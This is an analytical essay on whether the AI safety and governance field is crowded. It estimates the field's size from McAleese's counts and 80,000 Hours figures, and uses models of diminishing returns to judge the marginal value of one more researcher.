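# Crowding and the value of one more researcher in AI safety and governance

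## What crowding means, and how people enter the field

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its research and engineering part is called technical safety, while AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer AI. Corporate compliance, which keeps a company's AI products within existing rules, sometimes shares job titles with AI governance but is a separate occupation. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

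People in and around the field disagree about whether it has become so crowded that one more person adds little. The disagreement starts from two seemingly conflicting facts: employers report that they cannot find the people they need, and the training programmes that lead to those employers reject more than nine applicants in ten. MATS (2026), a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, counted about 2,200 applicants for its summer round and made about 120 offers. Yet when inviting those applications, it described reducing AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. In governance, the research institute GovAI reported 1,300 applicants for its winter 2026 fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*.

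One round of the policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, drew thousands of applications. In the same period, according to 80,000 Hours, IAPS was looking for someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* describes a similar contrast at an online panel in May 2026. The speakers explained how urgently the field needed more people, while audience members who had just been turned down by a new training residency grew frustrated in the chat.

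80,000 Hours' explanation is that a job may draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. That is probably a good part of the answer, but it leaves open whether the others could have become suitable with training, who would have trained them, and whether there would have been money and useful work for them afterwards.

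### The basic terms

The *average value* of a field's workers is what they achieve together divided by their number, and the *marginal value* is what one more person would add. Six cooks in a small kitchen may make 120 meals an evening, or twenty each, while a seventh who has to wait for a free stove adds only five. Someone deciding whether to enter a field needs to know the marginal value, and the average is a poor guide to it. Another recruit may add little to a field that already gets excellent results, while a stalled field may need just one good manager.

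*Diminishing returns* set in when each additional person adds less than the one before. A family picking apples fills its first basket from the low branches but needs a ladder to fill the last. 80,000 Hours argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that returns diminish across whole problems too, because people take the best opportunities first. It considers this the norm, but allows that returns may increase with size at very small scales, and that this happens more often within a single organisation than across a problem.

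*Neglectedness* is how few people or how little money a problem receives, and *crowdedness* is the opposite. If two beaches are equally littered but only one has volunteers, the other is more neglected, and an hour's work there clears more rubbish. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem with 100 full-time workers gets eight points and one with 1,000 gets six. Such counts often use full-time equivalents (FTE), in which two half-time workers count as one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a weakness in this measure, which is that neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* adds a second weakness and proposes counting the people and money behind a particular solution instead of the whole problem. For example, even with a thousand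 people in AI safety, a promising line of work may have nobody on it.

*Crowding* is entry that reduces what other workers or applicants can achieve or obtain, just as one more car on a slow motorway delays everyone behind it. An *entrant* is anyone who starts, or tries to start, full-time work in the field. A field that is tiny relative to the problem it faces can still be crowded if it has no way to absorb entrants.

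That ability to take people in is its *absorptive capacity*, meaning how many newcomers it can supervise, employ and fund in a given time without losing quality. Economists use the term for foreign aid. *Aid Absorption* (Haider, 2018) describes it as how much additional money a country can use without marked waste or harmful side effects, and cites Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Haiti's needs were enormous, but observers worried that aid had overwhelmed its weak state institutions and that the country could spend only a fraction of it effectively. Absorptive capacity limits how fast a field can grow, so a field with useful work for ten thousand people may be able to take in only a few hundred of them this year.

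*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a choice makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. It depends on *replaceability*, the extent to which somebody else would have done the same work. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours gives the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations but whose true impact is smaller than a hundred lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post.

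A central question is how far this reasoning applies to skilled jobs. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* holds that the next-best candidate, with similar values and skills, would usually have done the job. 80,000 Hours came to give replaceability less weight, arguing that a skilled post often stays empty when the chosen person declines, because there is no suitable substitute. A recent example comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal from its staff, reports that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organization usually ends up with one fewer grantmaker, and that hiring rounds routinely close below their target. Each description can be true of some posts, but an applicant seldom knows which one fits the post they are considering.

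*Heavy-tailed talent* is a distribution of ability or output in which a few people account for much of the total, as a handful of novels bring in most of a publisher's income. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review of research, 80,000 Hours found that the best tenth of workers in many ordinary jobs produce about a quarter of all output. In a sample of start-ups, by contrast, about 1% of founders held 80% of the total equity. Science lies towards the heavy-tailed end. Past results overstate how much people differ, because luck is heavy-tailed too, as in a lottery that makes a few people rich although every ticket had the same chance. Employers can select only for the differences they can predict, which 80,000 Hours guesses are still heavy-tailed in some important domains, though less so than past results suggest. If that is right for AI safety, the value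 of "one more researcher" varies so much from person to person that a single figure for it is of little use.

### Four meanings of "crowded"

People who call AI safety crowded may have any of four complaints in mind.

There may be too many applicants per job. Job-seekers see this kind of crowding, and it leaves them with long odds and much wasted effort. By itself, it doesn't show whether the work is worth doing or whether more of it would help.

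There may be too many researchers per worthwhile problem. The page *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* on Issa Rice's wiki quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen on the misery of a field where "17 people all trying to do exactly the same thing" get in each other's way. In such a field, an extra researcher duplicates work, and the money spent on their salary achieves little.

The field may have too few supervisors for its newcomers. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that a senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even where an organisation has the money to hire more.

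There may also be too little money per project. *tilmanr's Shortform* objects to plans for more training programmes on the grounds that the field is short of money, and therefore of paid positions, so graduates would have no jobs to go to.

A small example shows that each can occur alone. In an imaginary field, ten senior researchers supervise two juniors each, and exactly twenty people apply for the twenty junior posts. The field has sixty problems worth a researcher's time, and all thirty researchers have a project with enough money for equipment. We can then change one thing at a time.

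| Change | Applicants per junior post | Researchers per problem | Juniors per supervisor | Projects with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| 200 people apply | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Only ten of the problems prove worthwhile | 1 | 3 | 2 | 30 of 30 |
| Five seniors stop supervising | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 30 of 30 |
| The equipment budget falls by two thirds | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 of 30 |

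The acceptance rate would be a misleading measure of how crowded the problems are in both of these cases. When 200 people apply, 180 of them don't get a job, although half the problems have nobody working on them. When only ten problems prove worthwhile, every applicant gets a job, but three people work on each problem.

In practice, one shortage tends to produce another. When employers won't hire juniors because nobody has time to supervise them, they open fewer posts, and the queue for jobs gets longer. A lack of money can also lengthen the queue. Applicants get the same rejection letter in both cases, but more grants would shorten the queue only where a lack of money was the cause.

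### Routes, employers and funders

People usually enter the field through an introductory course, then a fellowship, then a first job. BlueDot Impact, the best-known course provider, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety, though many would presumably have done so anyway. A fellowship is a training placement with a mentor that lasts weeks or months and is sometimes unpaid. MATS, one of the more generous programmes, offers its summer 2027 fellows twelve weeks with free housing and food, a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that year's programme, with extensions of six months or more for some fellows. Fellowships matter to employers because they give them time to assess a candidate. The people MATS interviewed trusted direct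 experience of working with somebody, or the word of a colleague who had it, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This route serves researchers best. There are far fewer fellowships for people who want to run programmes, manage staff or do other *fieldbuilding* (recruiting, training, funding and organising people for the field, instead of doing its research or policy work), and Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, considers personal connections their most promising way in.

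Five kinds of employer hire most of these people. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. According to MATS, outsiders can get research jobs at these companies, but the companies mostly use engineers they already employ to build safety measures into products. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center do technical research, and think tanks such as IAPS work on policy. Governments have set up their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities employ researchers and train doctoral students, but they compete with industry for them. The AI researcher David Krueger told the news site Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that many colleagues feel they must join a company to work on state-of-the-art models, even though some company staff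 have little more access than academics. The 129 alumni of Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, have gone to all five kinds of employer. Zurek notes that people working on US policy generally have to live in or near Washington, that those working on EU policy have to live in Brussels, and that some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance.

Companies and governments pay their own safety staff, while most of the rest of the field depends on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, by Zurek's estimate. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts its expected 2026 AI grants from its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, at roughly $1 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy are smaller funders. All three support MATS. Only some 30 to 60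 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, so a project may go without a grant because nobody has had time to examine it. The shortage of money that tilmanr complains of can therefore exist despite the billion dollars.

### The two positions

Those who call the field crowded point out that employers and programmes already turn away large numbers of able people, so one more applicant mainly lengthens the queue. They conclude that someone with other good options will usually do more good in a field that fewer people are trying to enter.

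Those who call the field understaffed, including 80,000 Hours, argue that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in money and staff, and that important jobs stay open for lack of suitable candidates. They conclude that one more capable person can still make a large difference, especially in roles that few qualified people apply for.

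## How many people work on AI safety and governance

Whether the field is crowded depends partly on its size, which estimates put at about a thousand to several thousand people. The most recent detailed count, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical safety and 500 in what McAleese calls non-technical work, which is mostly governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 for technical and 100 for non-technical work.

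### How McAleese made the count

McAleese first listed organisations, using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find candidates and then visiting their websites. The technical list has 70 entries, from the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs down to independent researchers, who count as one each.

McAleese estimated the number of FTEs at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. The final figure for each was "an intuitive guess". The technical entries add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations that had closed. The 500 non-technical FTEs come from a second list, which covers 49 organisations. Its largest entries are the European AI Office, with 50, and GovAI, with 40.

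Finally, McAleese fitted curves to the field's history, assuming that each organisation had been its 2025 size since its founding because yearly staff figures weren't available. The exponential curves rise by 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% a year for technical organisations. A straight line fitted non-technical work well, and McAleese estimates growth there at about 30% a year. That can only be a rough average, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

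### How fast the field has grown

The counts for 2022 and 2025 imply faster growth than the curves do. Technical safety grew from 300 to 600 in those three years, or about 26% a year. The whole field grew from 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year.

Both methods have flaws, which bias their results in opposite directions. The 2025 list is more thorough than the 2022 one, so some of the apparent growth comes from organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese hadn't counted. This matters most for non-technical work. Organisations founded by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the FTEs on the 2025 list, three times what McAleese counted in 2022. They have surely hired people since, but they are unlikely to have tripled in size, so the 40% figure is probably too high.

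McAleese's curves overstate the number of researchers in the early years, which makes later growth look slower than it was. They show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year it was founded. The model also has about 50 people doing this work in total in 2015. A commenter who knew the field then remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

The founding dates in McAleese's table provide another check on the growth rate. Technical organisations founded in 2023 or later have 243 of the 629 technical FTEs. If the older ones had stayed the same size, technical safety would have had 386 FTEs in 2022 and grown by 16% a year since. This estimate leaves out all hiring by established employers such as Anthropic, so it is close to a minimum. Growth of between 16% and 26% a year seems most likely for the kind of organisation McAleese lists. Another commenter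 thought growth was levelling off in 2025, but McAleese replied that the year had three months left.

### Who is missing

Readers questioned McAleese's estimates for the large AI companies, which were 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had used the companies' research agendas and publications, counted only teams working full time on technical safety, and accepted that the result might be too low.

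A newspaper tally from six months later shows how much headcounts depend on the definition of safety work. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the big AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The website Mentat reports the figure as 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of their staff, with roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's figure for OpenAI is 25, including governance staff, and six months of hiring can't explain a gap that large. Mentat points out that the column never defines a safety role. The term can cover alignment research (making AI systems act as intended), attacking models to find their weaknesses, policing how customers use them, and policy work. Replacing McAleese's 25 with 200 would raise the estimate for the whole field by about a sixth, even if nobody new had joined it.

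Universities are probably a bigger omission. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an academic working on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many researchers do safety work under another label, and Chinese institutes are largely missing from the count. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy and that it wouldn't include somebody who splits their time between safety and other research on language models. In a 2024 reply to the forum user Vaipan, McAleese had suspected that safety work was growing faster in universities than in the new nonprofits.

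Other errors inflate the count. McAleese lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The technical total also includes 48 FTEs at MATS and two research hubs, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety. Many of these people run programmes and offices instead of doing research.

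On balance the omissions are probably larger. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions always went upward. The 2022 analysis had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the new one has more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if the pattern continued, the true figure would be 50% to 100% higher than the present one, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. This extrapolation goes too far, because part of the revision came from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, while the new analysis assumes their size is constant, which raises the estimate for every past year. But McAleese also found organisations that the earlier list had missed, and presumably others are still missing.

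80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a profile of the risk that people lose control of AI systems, says 1,100 may be an undercount, for much the same reason the academic gave. It estimates, without explaining how, that there are "a few thousand people working on major AI risks", not all of them concerned with loss of control. 80,000 Hours' career guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, gives about 1,000 for research on alignment and control. That number comes from McAleese's total, which includes 500 people who do non-technical work, so the figure for research alone would be closer to 600.

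80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni work full-time on safety, which is a further reason to think that 1,100 is too low, at least on a broad definition. If BlueDot and McAleese defined safety work the same way, about nine in ten people in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. This is implausible, because BlueDot started only in 2021 and McAleese counted 400 people in the field a year later. The BlueDot figure is more recent, which explains some of the discrepancy. BlueDot may also count jobs that McAleese would not, such as a post in a ministry that deals with AI among other things. If BlueDot alumni made up a third of the field, the field would have about 3,000 people, in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate.

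| Who counts as working on AI safety | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Technical staff of organisations focused on safety, September 2025 (McAleese) | 604 |
| The same, plus governance, policy and advocacy (McAleese) | about 1,100 |
| Safety staff of any kind at four AI companies, March 2026 (Olson, according to Mentat) | 373 |
| BlueDot alumni in full-time safety roles (80,000 Hours) | nearly 1,000 |
| Everyone working on major AI risks (80,000 Hours) | a few thousand |

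These groups overlap, so adding the rows would count many people twice. A reasonable guess is that 600 to 1,000 people worked on technical safety, narrowly defined, in late 2025. The total for safety and governance together is plausibly 2,000 to 3,000 if it includes academics and the wider safety staff of the AI companies.

### Compared with the AI industry

80,000 Hours' career guide estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people do research on frontier AI, the most capable systems. That would be at most about 17 frontier researchers for each of McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers. A commenter on McAleese's post estimated that capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful, grows by 30% to 40% a year.

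Total staff numbers are a poor substitute for counts of researchers. OpenAI reportedly planned in March 2026 to nearly double its workforce that year, to about 8,000. But Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) notes that the new staff would include salespeople, product managers and specialists who help businesses use its tools. The research group Epoch AI also found that job adverts at leading AI companies were concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. It warns that adverts show which posts a company wants to fill, but provide little information about its existing staff. A fair comparison needs a definition as strict as the one for safety. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses such a definition for the US job market, counting only jobs that require specialised skills and contribute directly to the technical development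 of AI systems.

The gap in money is much wider. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised about $94 billion by October 2025, roughly twice the total of a year earlier. The guide puts spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion a year, which it describes as a generous order-of-magnitude figure. This includes only grants and government money, not the AI companies' own safety teams. Even if those teams cost several billion dollars, that would be small compared with the hundreds of billions that the guide says companies invest each year in more powerful AI.

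### When the head count and the ratio disagree

Suppose a town has ten fire inspectors and 1,000 buildings. Ten years later, it has twenty inspectors and 4,000 buildings. The inspectors' office is more crowded, but each inspector has twice as many buildings to check.

AI safety may be in the same position. If 600 technical safety researchers grow by 21% a year and 10,000 frontier researchers by 35%, after three years there will be about 1,060 safety researchers and 24,600 frontier researchers. Safety will have gained 460 people, but the number of safety researchers per hundred frontier researchers will have fallen from 6 to 4.3. If safety instead grew by 40% a year, the rate implied by the two head counts for the whole field, it would slightly gain on the industry. The claim that safety is falling behind is well supported for money but less certain for staff.

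The more useful measure for a new researcher depends on the work. Companies that release more models create more pre-release testing to do, so the ratio is the better guide for that work. A mathematical proof about how AI systems behave needs to be found only once, however many engineers the industry employs, so the number of people already looking for it matters more. How much each additional person changes the value of the next is a question of diminishing returns.

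Neither measure shows how many people the problem needs. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* compares the few thousand people it counts with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organization. These comparisons show that society puts far more effort into other problems. But most of those employees aren't researchers, and a large conservation staff isn't evidence that AI safety could use as many people.

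McAleese prefers to compare AI safety with large technical projects, such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. Both are rough figures from ChatGPT. The comparison suggests that a few thousand talented people might be enough. A commenter replied that having too few would be much worse than having too many. That is a good argument for growth if an extra researcher needs little besides a salary, but a weaker one if each also takes up the time of scarce supervisors.

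### A large field with nearly empty corners

McAleese assigns each technical organisation to one category, which gives a rough idea of what people work on. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has 122 FTEs. AI control, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, has eleven. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, has eight at organisations that are still active. One person is working on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain.

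The categories are crude, because all 40 of Anthropic's researchers are listed under interpretability and all 30 of Google DeepMind's under miscellaneous research, whatever they work on. The true figure for control in particular is therefore probably higher. Still, the areas differ so much in size that the field's total is a bad guide to any one of them. Someone joining interpretability has more than a hundred colleagues to learn from and compete with, while someone joining agent foundations would increase its workforce by an eighth.

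Some questions have few people working on them in any category. 80,000 Hours' career guide says that only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, and only a handful on how society should treat AI systems that might be conscious. The guide gives no usable source for the first number, and both numbers depend on how the topic is defined, but even a figure several times higher would be small compared with a thousand.

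A research question isn't worth working on just because few people study it. Agent foundations has so few researchers partly because its largest employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, closed its technical programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy. A newcomer would want to know why the institute stopped before taking up the same work.

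## How the value of one more researcher changes as a field grows

To get from a head count to the value of one more person, one needs a theory of how results depend on numbers. In this field the usual starting point is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. 80,000 Hours, which calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", writes it as three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
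- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in people
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in people ÷ extra person

When the terms are multiplied together, the middle ones cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. The neglectedness ratio is one divided by the number of people already in the field. One person joining a field of 1,100 increases its staff by 1/1,100, or 0.09%. In a field of 2,200, the increase is 0.045%.

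If doubling the field would solve 10% of the remaining problem whatever the field's size, then each of the 1,100 recruits who double a field of 1,100 people solves 0.009% of the problem on average. Each of the 2,200 recruits who double a field of 2,200 solves half as much, 0.0045%.

That result depends on the words "whatever the field's size". If every researcher always solved 0.01% of the problem, doubling a field of 1,100 would solve 11% of it and doubling a field of 2,200 would solve 22%. Solvability would double as neglectedness halved, and the next recruit would be worth as much as before. The formula holds in both cases, so it can't show that crowding lowers anyone's value unless we also know how returns diminish.

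On the points scale that 80,000 Hours uses, doubling the size of a field lowers its score by only 0.6 points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points between problems as reasonably clear and a gap of three or less as a close call. Personal fit can add up to four points, and moving from a bad fit to a reasonable one adds two, a factor of ten. Choosing whether to count people or money can also change the score by more than a doubling does. AI safety scores about six by head count but four by spending, which is roughly $1 billion a year, and 80,000 Hours advises using the lower score.

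### When people take the best opportunities first

The most common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, derived this from the order in which people solve problems.

Suppose a field has thirty open problems of equal value. Ten of them take one person-year each (one person's full-time work for a year), ten take ten person-years and ten take a hundred. If people start with the easiest, the first ten problems take 10 person-years, the next ten 100 and the last ten 1,000. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the work. When a field follows this pattern, the value of one more person-year is inversely proportional to the total effort so far, so it halves whenever that total doubles.

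The derivation needs three assumptions. Difficulty must vary widely, with about as many problems between one and ten person-years as between ten and a hundred. Hard problems must be no more valuable than easy ones on average, and no single discovery may dwarf the rest. Researchers don't need to know in advance which problems are easy. If they work on all of them at once, they still solve the easy ones first, though returns then diminish somewhat more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, with a hundred problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. With two hundred problems, the factor was 1.9. Cotton-Barratt gives this exception little weight because it arises when the model runs out of problems, whereas research usually raises new questions.

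AI safety may well violate the third assumption, since one reliable method for controlling advanced AI could be worth more than everything else the field produces. A similar curve can still describe the *expected* value of the work. If a solution is equally likely to take 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, 2,000 to 4,000 or 4,000 to 8,000, then each of these doublings of effort has the same chance of reaching it. Logarithmic returns are therefore a sensible guess for someone who knows little about a problem, though an estimate based on more knowledge of it would be better.

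The evidence for logarithmic returns is indirect. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should arrive at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt cites two examples of this pattern. Nicholas Rescher described it for first-rate scientific discoveries in 1978, and new drug approvals in the US kept a steady pace while spending grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the drug figures may have other causes too. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whom Cotton-Barratt also cites, compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones, where returns diminish more slowly. AI safety is young, so the square-root relationship deserves some weight, although counting good contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

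80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* calls the logarithmic curve the most plausible, but says returns could diminish faster or slightly more slowly.

### When people duplicate each other's work

Another reason to expect diminishing returns is that researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". When two laboratories race for the same result, the one that finishes second adds little.

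The growth model that Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed has become a standard way to express this. It can be written as

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The power λ (lambda) measures duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they produce only 68% more, and the value of one more researcher falls by 16%.

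| How results depend on effort | Fall in marginal value when effort doubles | Fall when effort grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | none | none |
| Power of 0.75 | 16% | 44% |
| Square root | 29% | 68% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 90% |

When a field doubles, the value of one more researcher falls by 16% if total value grows as the 0.75 power of the number of researchers, and by half if it grows as the logarithm. A 16% loss hardly matters to someone deciding whether to join, but a loss of half might tip a close decision. After tenfold growth, one more researcher is worth more than five times as much under the 0.75 power as under the logarithm.

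Duplication and the loss of easy problems can occur together, and Jones's equation has a separate term for each. The power φ (phi) on existing ideas determines whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. If several people were searching a house, better coordination would stop them opening the same drawer twice, but it wouldn't help once they had searched all the obvious places.

Research effort also depends on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the growth of AI research effort as an average of the growth in human labour, computing for experiments and computing for running AI models, weighted by each one's share of spending. If salaries are half of all spending, adding 10% more staff without more computing raises research effort by only about 5%. With that share and a λ of 0.75, doubling the staff alone would cut the value of one more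 researcher by 35%. If a field's computing budget grows faster than its staff, the value of one more researcher can rise.

### What would decide between the two curves

The two mechanisms imply different predictions about the recent past. By McAleese's counts, the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If duplication were the only source of diminishing returns, with a λ of 0.75, the field should now produce about 2.1 times as many important results a year as it did in 2022. If returns to accumulated work were logarithmic and growth had been steady, the yearly number should have stayed about the same. The predictions differ enough to test, even allowing for people the 2022 count missed.

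Important results are hard to count. The number of papers rises with the number of authors, whatever the papers contain, and citations rise with the number of people available to cite, so neither is a good measure. A better test might be to have experienced researchers rank results from both years without seeing the dates. Funders could also compare the best project they left unstaffed this year with the best from three years ago. If this year's is just as good, the field hasn't used up its best opportunities. Duplication would show up as several teams publishing the same finding within months of each other.

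How quickly returns seem to diminish also depends heavily on the unit of measurement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen steeply if we count doublings. But a chip holds about a million times as many transistors as it did then, so each researcher adds tens of thousands of times more transistors than before. For AI safety, the equivalent choice is between counting findings and counting reductions in risk. Findings are easier to count, but people enter the field to reduce risk.

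### When the next person adds more than the last

Each new researcher can also add more value than the last, which 80,000 Hours thinks may happen while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. AI safety as a whole has passed that size, but some of its subfields, such as agent foundations, haven't.

The value of one more researcher can rise as a field grows, partly because some projects need a minimum team size. If testing an AI model for dangerous biological knowledge takes a biologist, an engineer and someone who can persuade the company to give access, any two of them will achieve almost nothing until the third joins.

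Work on some problems brings no benefit until the problem is solved. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, raising worldwide spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made no visible difference, since neither sum could have paid for developing a vaccine and delivering it to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a visible difference. AI safeguards may be similar if a system can escape through any remaining gap.

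Shared tools become more valuable as the field grows. A programmer whose software saves every researcher 1% of their time adds the equivalent of 11 people to a field of 1,100, or 22 to a field of 2,200. Division of labour has a similar effect. A lone researcher has to write code, apply for grants and negotiate rent, while a larger group can hire a specialist for each task.

Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, argues that people who assume diminishing returns may overlook projects that need several people at once. In Broi's example, two people can each choose a small project or a large one that needs both of them. They achieve 1 if both choose the small project, 2 if both choose the large one and 0.6 if they split up. If each expects the other to choose the small project, each does best to choose it too, because 1 is more than 0.6. Someone who always asks where one more person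 would achieve the most right now would never start the large project. Where such projects exist, it can be better to save money until a whole team can start together.

Broi doesn't claim to have found one, and points out that the argument is limited because people seldom know how much effort will be enough. If the threshold could lie anywhere, each additional bit of effort has some chance of reaching it, and that chance may shrink as the total effort grows. Expected returns can then diminish even though the actual result is all or nothing. This applies to campaigns for a law and probably to much research. It applies less to the three-person testing team, where everyone can see that the biologist is missing.

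Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, cites a 2016 argument by Michael Dickens that work on existential risk showed no detectable diminishing returns. That is weak evidence today, because the field was much smaller then and its results are so hard to measure that returns could diminish considerably without anyone detecting it.

### Is neglectedness a good guide?

Critics of the framework first object that its three ratios, when multiplied, cancel to give what another person would achieve, which could be estimated directly. Defenders answer that it is easier to guess how much of a problem a doubled field would solve than the effect of a single recruit. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as an aid to thinking, but it doesn't make the guess about doubling any more reliable.

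The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because going from zero people to one is an infinite percentage increase. This matters in practice because people can draw the boundaries of a problem wherever they like. For example, if one poor person receives no aid, "helping this person" counts as a completely neglected problem, although it does no more good than helping the neighbour. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem will tend to look better than a broad one. It also assumes that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. These precautions are sensible, but they leave a lot to the scorer's judgement.

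Another objection is that returns diminish at different rates in different fields. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that the curves linking past investment to the value of the next dollar differ in scale and shape. A thousand people might exhaust the useful work on a single parasitic disease but barely make a start on reforming global governance. A small field can therefore be more crowded than a large one if its problem is much smaller. Supporters of AI safety work can fairly use this argument, since they think the problem is enormous, but they would still have to show that it contains many tasks a newcomer could do.

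The most serious objection in practice is that causes may be neglected for good reason. If all donors wanted the same things and had the same information, they would move money to wherever it did the most good until the last dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. The amount a cause received would then be no guide to the value of adding to it, and the causes with no money would be the worst ones. Real donors are far from this ideal, but the closer they come to it, the less useful neglectedness is for deciding where to give.

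80,000 Hours replies that society is very inefficient at doing good, and that some problems get too few resources because most people don't care about those affected, such as future generations. Someone who cares about them much more than average should expect to find good opportunities that others have left. That is a strong reason to think AI safety gets too few resources compared with the rest of the economy. It is a much weaker reason to choose one topic within AI safety over another, because the field's funders and researchers largely share the same aims and read the same papers, and they may have good reasons for leaving a topic almost empty.

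### Past work, future work and the time left

The value of one more researcher can depend on the work a field has already done as well as on how many people work in it now. 80,000 Hours contrasts malaria nets, which last about two years, with a malaria vaccine, which researchers need to invent only once. The value of buying more nets depends on how many people are buying them now, while the value of more vaccine research depends on all the research done so far. In AI safety, testing each new model is like buying nets, and inventing a test that works on all models is like inventing the vaccine.

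For the vaccine kind of work, doubling the staff initially lowers the value of one more researcher by less than the table suggests. A field of 1,100 people that has grown by 25% a year has done about 5,500 person-years of work, including this year's. If it stays at 1,100 people next year, the total will reach 6,600. If it doubles to 2,200, the total will reach 7,700, and under logarithmic returns an extra person-year will be worth 14% less than without the doubling, not 50% less. The gap widens as long as the larger staff stays, reaching 40% after ten years. If old results go out of date as AI changes, past work counts for less and the value of an extra person-year falls sooner.

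The value of one more researcher also depends on future work, because somebody else would otherwise do much of an entrant's work later. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medical research. Suppose spending grows by 3% a year and people gain six months of healthy life per decade. An extra 3% of total resources then adds about 0.6 months of healthy life, which is one year's progress. But it mostly brings that progress forward, and the lead shrinks as later spending grows. Crediting today's researcher with the full value of a discovery would assume that nobody else would ever have made it.

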